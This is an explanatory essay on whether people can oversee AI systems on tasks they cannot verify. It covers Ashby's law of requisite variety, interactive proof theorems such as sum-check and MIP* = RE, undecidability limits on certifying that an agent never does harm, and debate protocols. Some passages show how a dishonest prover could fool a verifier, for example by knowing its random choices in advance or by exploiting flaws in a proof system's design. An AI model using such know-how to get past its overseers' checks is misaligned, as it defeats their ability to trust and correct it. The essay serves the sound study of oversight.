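# AI tasks that cannot be efficiently verified, and what this means for human oversight

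## Ashby's law, the objection to human oversight, and the reply from checking

Human oversight of an AI system means that people can see what the system produces, judge it, and step in when they judge it bad. As AI systems take on harder work, the people in charge may no longer be able to do that work themselves. They can still oversee it if checking the work is much easier than doing it. Solving a large crossword can take an evening, while confirming that a finished grid fits the clues takes minutes. A task is efficiently verifiable when it has an easy check that a dishonest solver cannot fool. Many tasks people would like to give AI, such as choosing between research programmes or planning an intervention in an ecosystem, have no obvious check, and it is unclear how much human control depends on having one.

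The most general argument that human oversight must eventually fail comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. It rests on a theorem from 1956. In the popular version, a controller must be as complex as the thing it controls. This version leaves out a condition, and most of the disagreement is about that condition.

### The law and its condition

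W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He used "variety" to mean the number of distinct states or moves available to something, or the logarithm of that number. A regulator is anything that keeps a quantity within acceptable limits despite disturbances, such as a thermostat that keeps a water bath between 36 and 37°C or an autopilot that keeps an aircraft steady in gusty wind.

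Ashby derives the law from a game. Player D, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. Player R, the regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. The outcome is the entry where the row and column meet. Some tables make R's game trivial, so Ashby keeps only those in which no column contains the same outcome twice. In such a table, if R stays on one column, the outcome changes whenever D changes rows.

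To prove this, suppose R marks one entry in each row of the table and tries to mark as few different outcomes as possible. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so R must use a different column each time it repeats one. With c columns, R can mark the same outcome in at most c rows, so a table with r rows leaves at least r/c different outcomes. Ashby's example has nine rows and three columns. R can mark the outcome k in each of the first three rows, using a different column each time, but must mark a different outcome in the fourth row, and no strategy brings the total below three.

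A control room that faces 1,000 distinct faults and has 10 distinct responses will have at least 1,000/10 = 100 different outcomes over time if the table meets Ashby's condition, however skilled the operators are. They would need 1,000 responses to keep the outcome the same every time. If variety is measured as a logarithm, the division becomes subtraction and the law is $V_O \ge V_D - V_R$, where $V_O$, $V_D$ and $V_R$ are the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and responses. In base 2, the minimum variety of outcomes for the control room is 9.97 bits minus 3.32 bits, or about 6.6 bits, which is the logarithm of 100.

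Ashby also proved a version for disturbances that fluctuate continually. It replaces counts with Claude Shannon's entropy, the average uncertainty about a source in bits. The condition becomes that, for any fixed move by R, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The entropy of the outcomes is then at least $H(D) + H_D(R) - H(R)$, where $H_D(R)$ is the uncertainty about R's move that remains for someone who knows D's. For a given $H(R)$, the bound is lowest when $H_D(R)$ is zero, meaning R follows a fixed rule for responding to D, because any randomness in R's response uses up variety that could otherwise lower the bound.

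The condition on columns often fails in everyday life. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler prepares for one of three possible guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry; the cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Two bottles are enough for all three guests because sherry suits both Mr A and Mr C, so the sherry column contains "guest satisfied" twice. Ashby corrects for such repeats. If every outcome appears k times in each column where it occurs, the bound falls to r/(kc), or $V_D - \log k - V_R$ in logarithmic form. With k = 20, the control room's 1,000 faults and 10 responses leave at least 5 outcomes instead of 100.

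Living things rely heavily on this slack. A tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of blows and bites to the same negligible disturbance, without any skilled response from the tortoise. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page of the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, describes a bacterium that can do two things, move around at random more or less, and with these it finds food and avoids poisons in an environment that contains many kinds of both.

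Ashby stresses that his theorem does not depend on experiment. It concerns possible arrangements in a rectangular table, so no new device can overturn it. But filling in the table for a particular system requires facts about that system. Whether 1,000 faults need 1,000 different responses, for example, depends on the faults and cannot be deduced from the theorem.

### The objection and who makes it

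Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that a more capable system can produce more kinds of behaviour, including harmful ones, than its overseers have responses. By Ashby's law, some of that variety must reach the outcomes people care about. Human capacity stays about the same while AI capability grows, so the gap is widest for the most capable systems, which are the ones people most need to control. The argument does not depend on the AI being hostile. Even if the system is perfectly honest and consults its overseers whenever it is unsure, they can answer only so many questions a day, and the number of questions may grow with the system's activities.

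Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) state the objection most boldly in *The CASE Framework*, which proposes how companies should govern AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human intervention). They argue that the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, the tools they can use and their autonomy, while human cognitive variety is fixed, so unaided oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". Their formal condition for adequate oversight is $H(O) \ge H(A) - H(A|O)$, where H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system.

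Under the standard definitions of entropy, this inequality always holds. The right-hand side is the information that oversight and behaviour have in common, which cannot exceed the information in either one. An ineffective overseer therefore satisfies the condition as easily as an effective one, and the formula does not support the claim that oversight fails mathematically. Any support for that claim would have to come from the premise that the agents' many behaviours call for correspondingly many responses. *The CASE Framework* assumes this premise, which is the same as Ashby's column condition.

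Their second condition is more useful. It requires $V_{human} \times G \ge V_{agents}$ at peak load, where G is the gain from tools that extend human attention (automated triage, summaries, tiers of escalation and AI-assisted supervision). In the control room, G would have to be 100. Telukunta and colleagues conclude that a company should measure the gap and refuse to deploy until it has closed it, not that oversight is impossible. This seems sensible, but several of the tools are themselves AI systems, and somebody has to know whether the triage and summaries are right.

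Other writers put less weight on the law. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses it to argue that a one-off audit cannot be the only oversight of a fleet of agents, because the agents continuously generate new behaviour after the audit. It adds that this is "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", a caveat that stronger versions of the argument also need. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same worry in practical terms, arguing that effective oversight is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale and interact with one another, and that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may not help once an agent has done something irreversible.

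*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats variety more carefully. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it distinguishes a controller's intrinsic variety, which is what it could do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. The paper holds that Ashby's law concerns effective variety. A boiler may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but the house still gets cold if someone has configured the boiler never to run at full power. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year also fails, however powerful the boiler is. This is mostly bad news for human oversight, because a review board with the authority to halt a system has less control than its charter suggests if it has neither the habit of using that authority nor the reports that would prompt it to.

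But Chin and colleagues disagree that a person must match whatever they control. A shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes without controlling each sheep at every moment. They argue that no system has enough variety to handle every possible disturbance, so control always comes in degrees, and people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI systems around them.

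In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) concludes that the control problem is not solvable and that the best to hope for is AI that is safer but never 100% safe. He frames the problem in terms of computability theory rather than Ashby's law. He writes that computer scientists normally ask whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has shown AI control to be solvable even in principle. He then takes the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that people can fully verify and control something as simple as a program that plays tic-tac-toe. His opening argument is close to Ashby's in spirit, but it does not depend on counting responses, so refuting the counting argument would not refute it.

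A narrower form of the objection concerns how much an overseer can take in or pass on. Ashby held that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) applies this to AI judges, language models that grade the output of other models. A score from 1 to 5 carries at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, and the scores in its experiments carried only 1.56. Yet capacity does not seem to have been the main constraint. When the judge's report changed from a bare score to free text, typed identifiers or a certificate, the ranking of the variants followed the accuracy of their reports rather than their number of bits. Results also depended on how many of an instruction's constraints the judge could see. The feedback loop's result was −0.120 when the judge saw none of them, +0.042 when it saw 63%, and +0.048 when it saw them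 all, so most of the improvement had come by 63%.

### The reply from checking

The reply to the objection is that an overseer who can check a result need not reproduce the work behind it. If an AI system might give any of a million wrong answers to a question, the overseer does not need a million different responses. Rejection has the same outcome for all of them, which is that nobody acts on a wrong answer. The rejection column in Ashby's table therefore repeats one outcome a million times. The plain form of the law assumes that no column repeats an outcome, so its bound r/c no longer applies. This helps only if rejection is safe, as it usually is for a doubtful proof but may not be for a doubtful command to an aircraft in flight. The overseer must also be able to tell good answers from bad ones with far less work than it takes to find them, or the bottleneck just moves from acting to judging.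 The reply leaves open whether the objection still holds for tasks with no such check.

### What an efficient check is

Computer scientists have a precise account of checks like this. A powerful party called the prover makes a claim and may be lying, and a weak party called the verifier must decide whether to accept the claim. Here the prover is the AI system, and the verifier is a person or a simple program that people trust. The two exchange messages under fixed rules, and the verifier may toss coins before deciding.

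An efficient verification protocol is a set of such rules that meets four requirements. Completeness means that when the claim is true, an honest prover can make the verifier accept with high probability, say at least two-thirds. Soundness means that when the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability greater than, say, one-third. Repeating the protocol and taking the majority result can make both error probabilities as small as desired. The verifier must use far less effort than doing the task would take. The honest prover's effort should stay close to that of doing the task, since an AI system that needs a billion times as much effort to make its case will not, in practice, get a true claim accepted.

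Ashby happens to provide a check that meets three of these requirements and fails the fourth. He argues that knowledge of a large system can be partial but complete as far as it goes, and his example is multiplication. The full truth about multiplication includes facts like 14,792 × 4,183,584 = 61,883,574,528, but the rules for odd and even numbers form a small, closed part of it. A person who knows only that even times even is even can reject every odd answer to that problem. True answers always pass, the check takes almost no effort, and the prover has no extra work. But the check is not sound, because a dishonest prover can offer a wrong even number.

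A sound check exists for a related task, multiplying two large square tables of numbers (matrices), A and B. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found it in the 1970s. The prover supplies a table C as the claimed product. The verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time. A wrong C has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds with fresh lists. For tables with 10,000 rows, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, while twenty rounds of checking take at most six billion. An honest prover does no work beyond computing the product. The verifier needs only one response, rejection, for the astronomically many wrong tables C.

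To determine how far checks like this can reach, theorists sort problems into classes by the resources they need. A quantity grows polynomially if it grows like a fixed power of the problem's length n, such as n², and exponentially if it grows like 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins from a position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A program can try the lines of play one after another and reuse the same memory for each.

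NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a program can check in exponential time. The certificate may be exponentially long. For example, suppose a short program describes a map with 2ⁿ countries by reporting, for any two of them, whether they share a border. The problem is to decide whether the map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring countries always differ. A full colouring would prove that it can, but nobody could read it all for large n.

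RE, short for "recursively enumerable", is the class of problems for which some program eventually confirms every "yes" answer. The program has no time limit and may never answer when the correct answer is "no". The standard example is whether a given computer program ever stops. One can run it and wait, and if it stops, the answer is yes. Each of these three classes contains the one before it, and each marks the limit of some kind of protocol.

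Many tasks that people want from AI include steps that are not computations in the ordinary sense, such as judging whether a careful reader would find a paragraph misleading, or finding out what happens when two chemicals mix. Theorists model such a step as an oracle, a source of answers that a program can query but cannot look inside. Human judgment, a laboratory experiment and the web can all be treated as oracles. Oracles make checking harder because some of the most powerful protocols check a computation by breaking it into smaller steps, which is impossible for an oracle's answer.

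### Where checking runs out

For some claims, no verification protocol exists. Suppose a company asks an AI system to certify, for whatever control program it receives, that the program will never reach a forbidden state. Running the program will eventually reveal a forbidden state if it reaches one, but no amount of running can confirm that it never will. A single prover cannot provide that confirmation for every program, however powerful it is. If a protocol covered every program and its verifier always finished, one could work through all the possible exchanges, compute the prover's best chance of success, and so decide whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs. Engineers can and do prove particular programs safe, but no check works for every program.

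In other cases a protocol exists but requires more human judgments than people can supply. For example, an AI system might read ten million company documents before a lawsuit and report that none of them contains confidential legal advice. A lawyer has to judge whether a given document does. By reading a thousand documents at random, lawyers could estimate the share that contBread such advice to within about three percentage points. But a single such document would make the report false, and if there is only one, a random sample of a thousand has a one in ten thousand chance of including it. Unless someone with an interest in finding that document can point to it, the lawyers have to read all ten million, which is the work the AI system was supposed to save them.

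For other tasks, the outcome would show whether the AI was right, but it arrives too late or is too dangerous to try. Suppose an AI system recommends releasing mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population, to stop malaria in a region. Effects on the rest of the ecosystem might take decades to show, and nobody can recall the mosquitoes. Trials in cages measure a proxy, something observable now that stands in for the outcome that matters. Waiting for the outcome and then correcting it would work poorly too. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* quotes Ashby's point that a regulator which acts only on errors can never be perfect, because the better it holds the outcome steady, the less information it gets about the disturbance. Such a regulator has to let some errors through, and a single error in releasing the mosquitoes could be permanent.

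Finally, there may be no answer to check against. For example, an AI system ranks forty grant proposals by scientific promise, and experienced reviewers disagree with the ranking and with each other. The foundation that funds the top five can see in ten years what became of them, but it will never see what the other thirty-five would have produced. Citations and prizes are proxies, and the reviewers may disagree about those too. More time, money or computing power would not produce a correct ranking to compare this one with.

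## Theorems on which computations a weak verifier can check

Complexity theorists know exactly which purely computational tasks a weak verifier can check by questioning strong provers it has no reason to trust. The answer depends on how many provers the verifier can question and on what those provers share, but the verifier can learn a lot more than one might expect. These results apply only to problems that somebody has already stated precisely, so they do not cover the lawyers' documents or the ranking of grant proposals.

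Freivalds's check of a matrix product takes one message from the prover. Other claims seem to need far more messages. Suppose an AI system reports that no setting of 100 on/off switches in a chemical plant would open two particular valves at once. One setting that opens both would refute the report. But if the report is true, there may be no short certificate that proves it, and nobody can try all 2¹⁰⁰ settings. A verifier can still check the report by exchanging a series of messages with the prover.

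### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found the sumcheck protocol around 1990. It checks a claimed total of a polynomial's values over every combination of zeros and ones for its variables. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) describes how, with N variables, the protocol reduces a claim about $2^N$ values to a claim about the polynomial's value at one random point.

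Take $g(x,y) = xy + y$ and do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The four values are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 1, g(1,0) = 0 and g(1,1) = 2, so the true sum is 3. The prover claims 3, and the two parties proceed as follows.

1. The prover adds up over y but leaves x open, which gives g(X,0) + g(X,1) = X + 1, and sends X + 1.
2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, which matches the claim. It then picks a random number, 5. Since X + 1 is 6 at that point, the prover now has to defend the claim that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 6.
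3. The prover sends g(5,Y) = 6Y.
4. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 0 + 6 = 6, which matches again. It picks another random number, 7, where 6Y is 42.
5. The verifier works out g(5,7) = 35 + 7 = 42 for itself and accepts.

If the prover lies and claims 4, it can't send X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It has to send a different line, such as 2X + 1, whose values 1 and 3 add up to 4. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at 0, so any random number except 0 leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. If the verifier picks 5, the prover's line gives 11 but the true value is 6, so the prover must now claim that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 11. It might send 5Y + 3, whose values 3 and 8 add up to 11. The true line is 6Y, and the two meet only at 3. The verifier picks 7, gets 38 from the prover's line and 42 from g itself, and rejects.

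If the verifier had picked 3, both would have been 18 and the lie would have passed. The liar gets two such chances, each at most 1 in 101, so it escapes with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%, whichever lines it sends. The verifier must reveal each number only after it receives the corresponding line. A liar who knew in advance that the verifier would pick 5 could send 57X + 24, which adds up to 4 and has the correct value 6 at X = 5 (both modulo 101), and could answer honestly from then on.

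Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, proved the general bound in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. For a polynomial in n variables, a false claim passes with probability at most n times the polynomial's total degree, divided by the number of elements in the number system. They note that the highest degree in any single variable can be used instead of the total degree. In the example above, the highest degree in any single variable is 1, which gives 2/101, while the total degree is 2, which would give 4/101.

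The method saved the verifier no work with four terms, but it does with the plant's 100 switches. Writing "x and y" as xy, "not x" as 1 − x, and "x or y" as 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) turns the description of the plant into a polynomial that equals 1 for every bad setting and 0 for every other setting. The AI system's report that no setting is bad becomes the claim that the polynomial sums to 0 over all settings. The verifier reads 100 short polynomials and evaluates the big one once, while adding the terms directly would take about 10³⁰ evaluations. If the big polynomial has degree at most 3 in each of its 100 variables, and the parties calculate modulo the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, which is large enough that the count of bad settings cannot wrap round to 0, a false report passes with probability at most 300 in 1.7 × 10³⁸.

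### What one prover can prove

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE. A player can win a Hex position if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to the end of the game. "For every" turns into multiplication, and "there is" turns into the same formula as "or". Each of these conversions can double the degree of the polynomial, so the proof needs extra steps to bring the degree back down. The result is IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems for which a single prover can convince a verifier who works for polynomial time. A strong enough player could prove to a novice that Black wins from a given position, on a board of any size, without playing out every possible game for the novice.

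The theorem puts no limit on the prover's computing power, and the verifier still almost never accepts a false claim. For this kind of question, then, a gap in ability does not by itself take away the overseer's control over which answers to believe.

Every problem in IP is also in PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can compute the best possible prover's chance of making the verifier accept. The possible exchanges form a tree that branches wherever the prover chooses a message or the verifier tosses coins. The chance of acceptance at a coin toss is the average over the branches below it, and at a prover's choice it is the maximum. The tree has exponentially many branches but only polynomial depth, so the program can explore it one branch at a time and reuse its memory. The resulting probability is at least two-thirds if the answer to the original problem is yes and at most one-third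 if it is no.

Some natural problems lie beyond this limit. A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. Suppose the notation includes squaring, so that E² means one string matching E followed by another. Squaring the letter a forty times then gives a short expression for a string of about a trillion a's. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1972 that deciding whether two such expressions describe the same strings can take exponential memory. So no single prover can prove these equivalences in general to a polynomial-time verifier. Two provers might conceivably manage it, because nobody has proved that the problem lies outside NEXP, but most theorists would be surprised if they could.

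### What several provers can prove

A verifier gains a great deal from a second prover if the provers cannot talk to each other during questioning. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP* = RE*, explain why with a problem about dividing a network in two. Suppose the network is a huge social network in which everyone has the same number of friends. Two provers claim that it can be split into two teams so that at least 90% of friendships are between people on different teams. If the claim is false, no split gets above 60%. The verifier picks a friendship at random and gives each prover the name of one of the two friends, chosen at random, so that half the time both get the same name. Each prover replies with a team. The verifier accepts if the provers name the same team for the same person, or different teams for different people.

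If the claim is true, honest provers pass at least 95% of the time, and if it is false, no pair of provers passes more than 90% of the time. Repeating the test distinguishes the two cases. Each prover sees only one name and cannot adapt its answer to the other prover's question, so its answers amount to one fixed split of the entire network. The test therefore commits the provers to an enormous object, of which the verifier reads only two bits per test.

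The map with 2ⁿ countries is harder to check, because a colouring might break the rule at a single border that random questions would almost never hit. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund had the provers answer from a version of the colouring extended to a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind differ at most points, so a random question can expose a local fault. The verifier then uses sum-check to confirm that no border breaks the rule. They proved that MIP = NEXP, where MIP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can check with several separated provers.

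With several provers, the upper limit is NEXP, because the provers' strategies serve as a certificate that a program can check in exponential time. Each strategy is a table with exponentially many entries, one answer for each sequence of questions the prover might receive. Given all the tables, the program runs through every possible sequence of coin tosses and counts how often the verifier accepts. The one-prover method of exploring the tree and taking the best reply at each point doesn't work here, because a prover must give the same reply on every branch where it has seen the same messages.

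Truth in Presburger arithmetic lies outside NEXP. Its sentences are about whole numbers and can use addition and comparison, but cannot multiply one variable by another. For example, one true sentence says that every number from 8 upwards is a sum of threes and fives. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that an algorithm can decide whether any such sentence is true. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that, for some constant c, the worst cases among sentences of length n take at least $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps, even for a program that may guess a certificate first. This grows faster than the exponential time that NEXP allows.

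Ji and colleagues allow the provers to share quantum entanglement, a link between separate particles that permits coordination beyond any prior agreement but carries no messages. Entanglement might help liars pass tests they should fail. In a well-known two-player game, for example, it raises the maximum chance of winning from 75% to about 85%. But it also lets the verifier set tests that only entangled provers can pass. Ji and colleagues convert any computer program into a game that entangled provers can win with certainty if the program eventually stops, and with probability at most one-half if it never does. They do this by repeatedly compressing games, which reduces the verifier's work and increases the entanglement the provers need. The result is $\mathrm{MIP}^* = \mathrm{RE}$, where the asterisk marks the entanglement.

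The upper limit is again the easier part to prove. A program can search through entangled strategies in ever larger systems and at ever finer precision, and it will find a good one if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, which membership in RE permits. No physical AI system could play the honest prover in general, because the entanglement it needs grows with the running time of the program being checked. The theorem is therefore more relevant to mathematics and physics than to practical oversight.

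The set of programs that never halt is not in RE. If a procedure could eventually confirm, for every such program, that it never halts, then running the procedure alongside any given program would decide the halting problem, because either the program would halt or the procedure would confirm that it never does. Turing proved that the halting problem cannot be decided.

*MIPco = coRE* (Lin, 2025) uses a second mathematical model of entanglement, in which both provers measure one shared system and their measurements must not interfere with each other. Provers with this kind of entanglement can convince a verifier that a program never halts, but in general cannot convince it that one halts. The two models agree for finite systems, so the provers would need infinite ones. Nobody knows whether the second model describes anything in nature that the first does not. Lin notes that a known game could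 in theory test this, but it is impractical because its question and answer sets have around 10²⁰ elements.

### Whether an agent will ever do harm

The claim that an AI agent never does harm, on any input, at any time, has the same form as "this program never halts". As with the control program and its forbidden state, one run can refute the claim but no number of runs can prove it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it never produces a certain output. The same is true of any other property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others lack it.

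In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes to make agents corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them and shut them down, by giving them five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference to people first and the assigned task last. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can rewrite an agent arbitrarily, no algorithm can always determine whether the resulting agent will ever do harm. For any program P, an attacker could build an agent that sits idle while it runs P and does something catastrophic if P stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an agent ever does harm could also tell whether any program ever stops, which is known to be impossible. Nayebi concludes that practical oversight has to restrict the kinds of agent it allows, accept only statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response.

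Nayebi's remedy is to bound the horizon, so that the overseer asks only about the first H steps. This removes the undecidability. If the agent and its surroundings are deterministic and the starting point is known, the overseer can run them for H steps and check for harm, although an agent that waits until step H + 1 to cause harm will pass. Nayebi makes the stronger claim that a fast randomised test can decide whether the probability of harm within the horizon is exactly zero, even for agents that behave randomly.

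The proof does not show that a fast test can confirm an agent never does harm. The test runs the agent repeatedly, estimates how often it does harm, and declares it safe if the estimate is below one-quarter, so an agent that does harm in one run out of ten would usually pass. A fast test for whether the probability of harm is exactly zero would be a major breakthrough. An agent could use its coin tosses to choose a setting of the plant's 100 switches and do harm if the setting is bad. The test would then quickly determine whether any bad setting exists, and nobody knows how to solve such problems quickly in general.

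Sum-check recovers some of what the sampling test loses. The claim that no input up to a given length, and no sequence of coin tosses, leads to harm within H steps is the same kind as the one about the switches. The number of harmful runs is a sum, and a strong prover can convince a weak verifier that this sum is zero. Someone must first write the agent, its surroundings and the definition of harm as an explicit program, and the prover may need exponential time. Under those conditions, the verifier can soundly check the bounded claim, but no choice of H gives a sound check of the unbounded claim.

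Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, conclude from the halting problem that an accurate and trusted AI system will fail on some problems that people can solve. They consider an AI system that judges whether programs always stop, may answer "don't know", and is never wrong. They construct a program that takes as input another program and a record of the system's reasoning about it. If the record is genuine and ends in the verdict "always stops", the constructed program runs the other program and returns something different from its output. Otherwise it stops at once. Anyone who trusts the system can prove that the constructed program always stops, because it only runs programs that the system has judged to always stop. But the system can never give that verdict on the constructed program, because the program, run on itself and the record of that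 verdict, would have to return something different from its own output. They extend the result to other properties of programs, including some relevant to safety.

The argument is correct, but the program it relies on is built around one particular AI system's verdicts, and a second system could approve it without contradiction. An overseer seems unlikely to encounter such programs often, and one who wants to avoid wrong approvals loses little when the system answers "don't know" about them.

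### How much these limits matter for AI oversight

These worst-case results show that no method handles every instance of a problem, but they don't show how hard a particular instance is. Presburger arithmetic has a very high lower bound, yet tools for checking software routinely decide its sentences, because the ones that come up in practice are mostly short and simple in structure. An overseer can likewise avoid having to judge every possible agent by requiring each one to come with a proof of the property she cares about and rejecting any that doesn't. She will reject some safe agents, but undecidability doesn't prevent this approach, because she can check a finite proof.

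This also bears on Yampolskiy's complaint that nobody has shown AI control to be solvable in principle. Whether people can build useful agents that come with such proofs is an engineering question. Progress on large neural networks is discouraging so far, since nobody can prove much about their general behaviour.

Another, more basic reason to discount these limits is that an AI system runs on finite hardware for a finite time, so it can't solve these problems in general either. If nobody can decide whether two very large regular expressions are equivalent, an AI system's answer is useless and the overseer can ignore it. The worrying cases are tasks that the AI system can do but the overseer can't check. The limits still matter, however, when the AI system acts instead of answering. It can release an agent whose long-run behaviour nobody can predict, and the release is no safer because the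 AI system can't predict it either.

For tasks that an AI system can carry out, the prover's effort matters as much as the verifier's. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum gave a protocol in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time. The protocol treats the computation as layers of simple operations, each taking its inputs from the layer below. The prover first states the output. A run of sum-check then reduces the claim about the output layer to a claim about the layer below it, at a random point. The prover and verifier repeat this step down to the input, which the verifier can examine directly.

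When a computation has a trillion operations, arranged in 1,000 layers of a billion each, checking each layer takes about 60 exchanges, so the verifier handles around 60,000 short messages and reads the input once. The protocol requires the connections between layers to follow a regular pattern, and it saves little when the computation is one long chain of steps that must happen in order. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on the machine-checked proof of sum-check to verify the central part of this protocol, which is named GKR after its inventors' initials.

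In the 1990s, Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali found another method that also works for long chains. Theorists had shown how to rewrite the record of a computation so that any error spreads through it and a reader can detect it by checking a few random places. The rewritten record is too long to send, so in Kilian's protocol the prover sends a short fingerprint of it, made with a cryptographic hash function, and then reveals the few places the verifier asks for, along with data showing that they match the fingerprint. Micali removed the need for the verifier to ask by using the hash function to select the places, so the prover can publish one short proof that anyone can check. Modern versions of these proofs are fast enough for commercial use, and Thaler (2025) argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that the fastest designs are fast because they use sum-check.

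Computer scientists call these cryptographic versions "arguments", because false proofs exist but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier theorems give, because it holds only against provers who can't break the hash function, whereas sum-check holds against any prover. The difference matters more than usual if the prover might be better at mathematics than everyone who has tried to break the hash function.

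Design mistakes are probably the bigger danger for now. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues list several in published or deployed proof systems. In one, public setup data contained extra information that made the system insecure and affected the cryptocurrency Zcash. In another, the description of a method like Micali's left some values out of the hash, and several implementations were vulnerable as a result. A capable, dishonest prover would look for errors like these rather than try to find a flaw in the theorem.

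With those cautions, an overseer can check that an AI system did a well-specified computation correctly, using a small fraction of the computation needed to repeat it. But this shows only that the stated computation took place. For example, a bank could obtain a proof that a particular model, given a particular application, produced the output "approve". The bank could then detect whether someone had secretly swapped in a cheaper model, but it would still not know whether the applicant can repay the loan. Likewise, a proof that a company trained a model on the stated data with the stated code would not show whether the model is honest.

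Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) argue in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that all the classical methods for efficient checking require a mathematically precise task, whereas the main evidence about what people want comes from asking them. They note that IP = PSPACE fails once a computation can consult a black box such as human judgment, and they make two provers compete to recover efficient checking. In the sum-check example above, the verifier's last step was to compute g(5,7). A lawyer's yes-or-no judgment of a document has no value at 5 and 7, so the verifier could not complete that step.

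## Theorems on computations that depend on human judgment or experiment

Suppose four documents are labeled (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and J is 1 for a document that contains confidential legal advice and 0 for one that doesn't. The lawyer can supply these four values by reading the documents. A verifier might try to make sum-check work by also giving J a value at (5,7), where there is no document.

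J(5,7) then has a natural meaning, because exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable fits the four answers. Modulo 101, its value at (5,7) is

$$24\,J(0,0) - 28\,J(0,1) - 30\,J(1,0) + 35\,J(1,1).$$

All four judgments affect this value, so the verifier needs all four from the lawyer to compute it. With ten million documents, she would need ten million judgments, and the protocol would not reduce the number she has to request. She also can't rely on the prover to report the value, because a lying prover would report whichever value made its false claim pass.

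A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because for some oracles a program using polynomial memory can solve problems whose answers no single prover can prove. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that MIP = NEXP does not relativise either.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes a rule from the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". This is because overseers can question a human reviewer but cannot express the reviewer's judgment as a polynomial.

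The team offers this as a rule of thumb and would welcome exceptions, because methods that do not relativise are often stronger. The rule applies where people do the checking. If a program can do the checking, sum-check still works. Even a theorem that relativises may be of little use in practice, because the AI system and the overseer consult the same oracle, which represents the limits of human judgment but not those of the AI system's own hunches.

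### Why the verifier has to repeat the queries

Suppose an AI system reports that none of the ten million documents contains confidential advice. The lawyers can use any protocol that accepts a true report at least two-thirds of the time and has them read 100,000 documents. They read 1% of the archive, so there is some document that they read with probability at most 1%. If someone adds confidential advice to that document, a dishonest AI system can send the same messages an honest one would have sent before the change, and the lawyers will notice nothing unless they read that document. They therefore accept the false report at least 65% of the time. To get this below one-third, they would have to read at least a third of the archive.

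This argument uses an unusual archive, with at most one bad document. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that the difficulty also arises with a random oracle, whose answer to each new question is a coin toss that stays fixed from then on. No succinct argument, meaning one that takes far less time to check than the computation takes to run, covers every computation that queries such an oracle. The theorem rules out arguments as well as proofs, so even cryptographic methods like Kilian's cannot work for all such computations.

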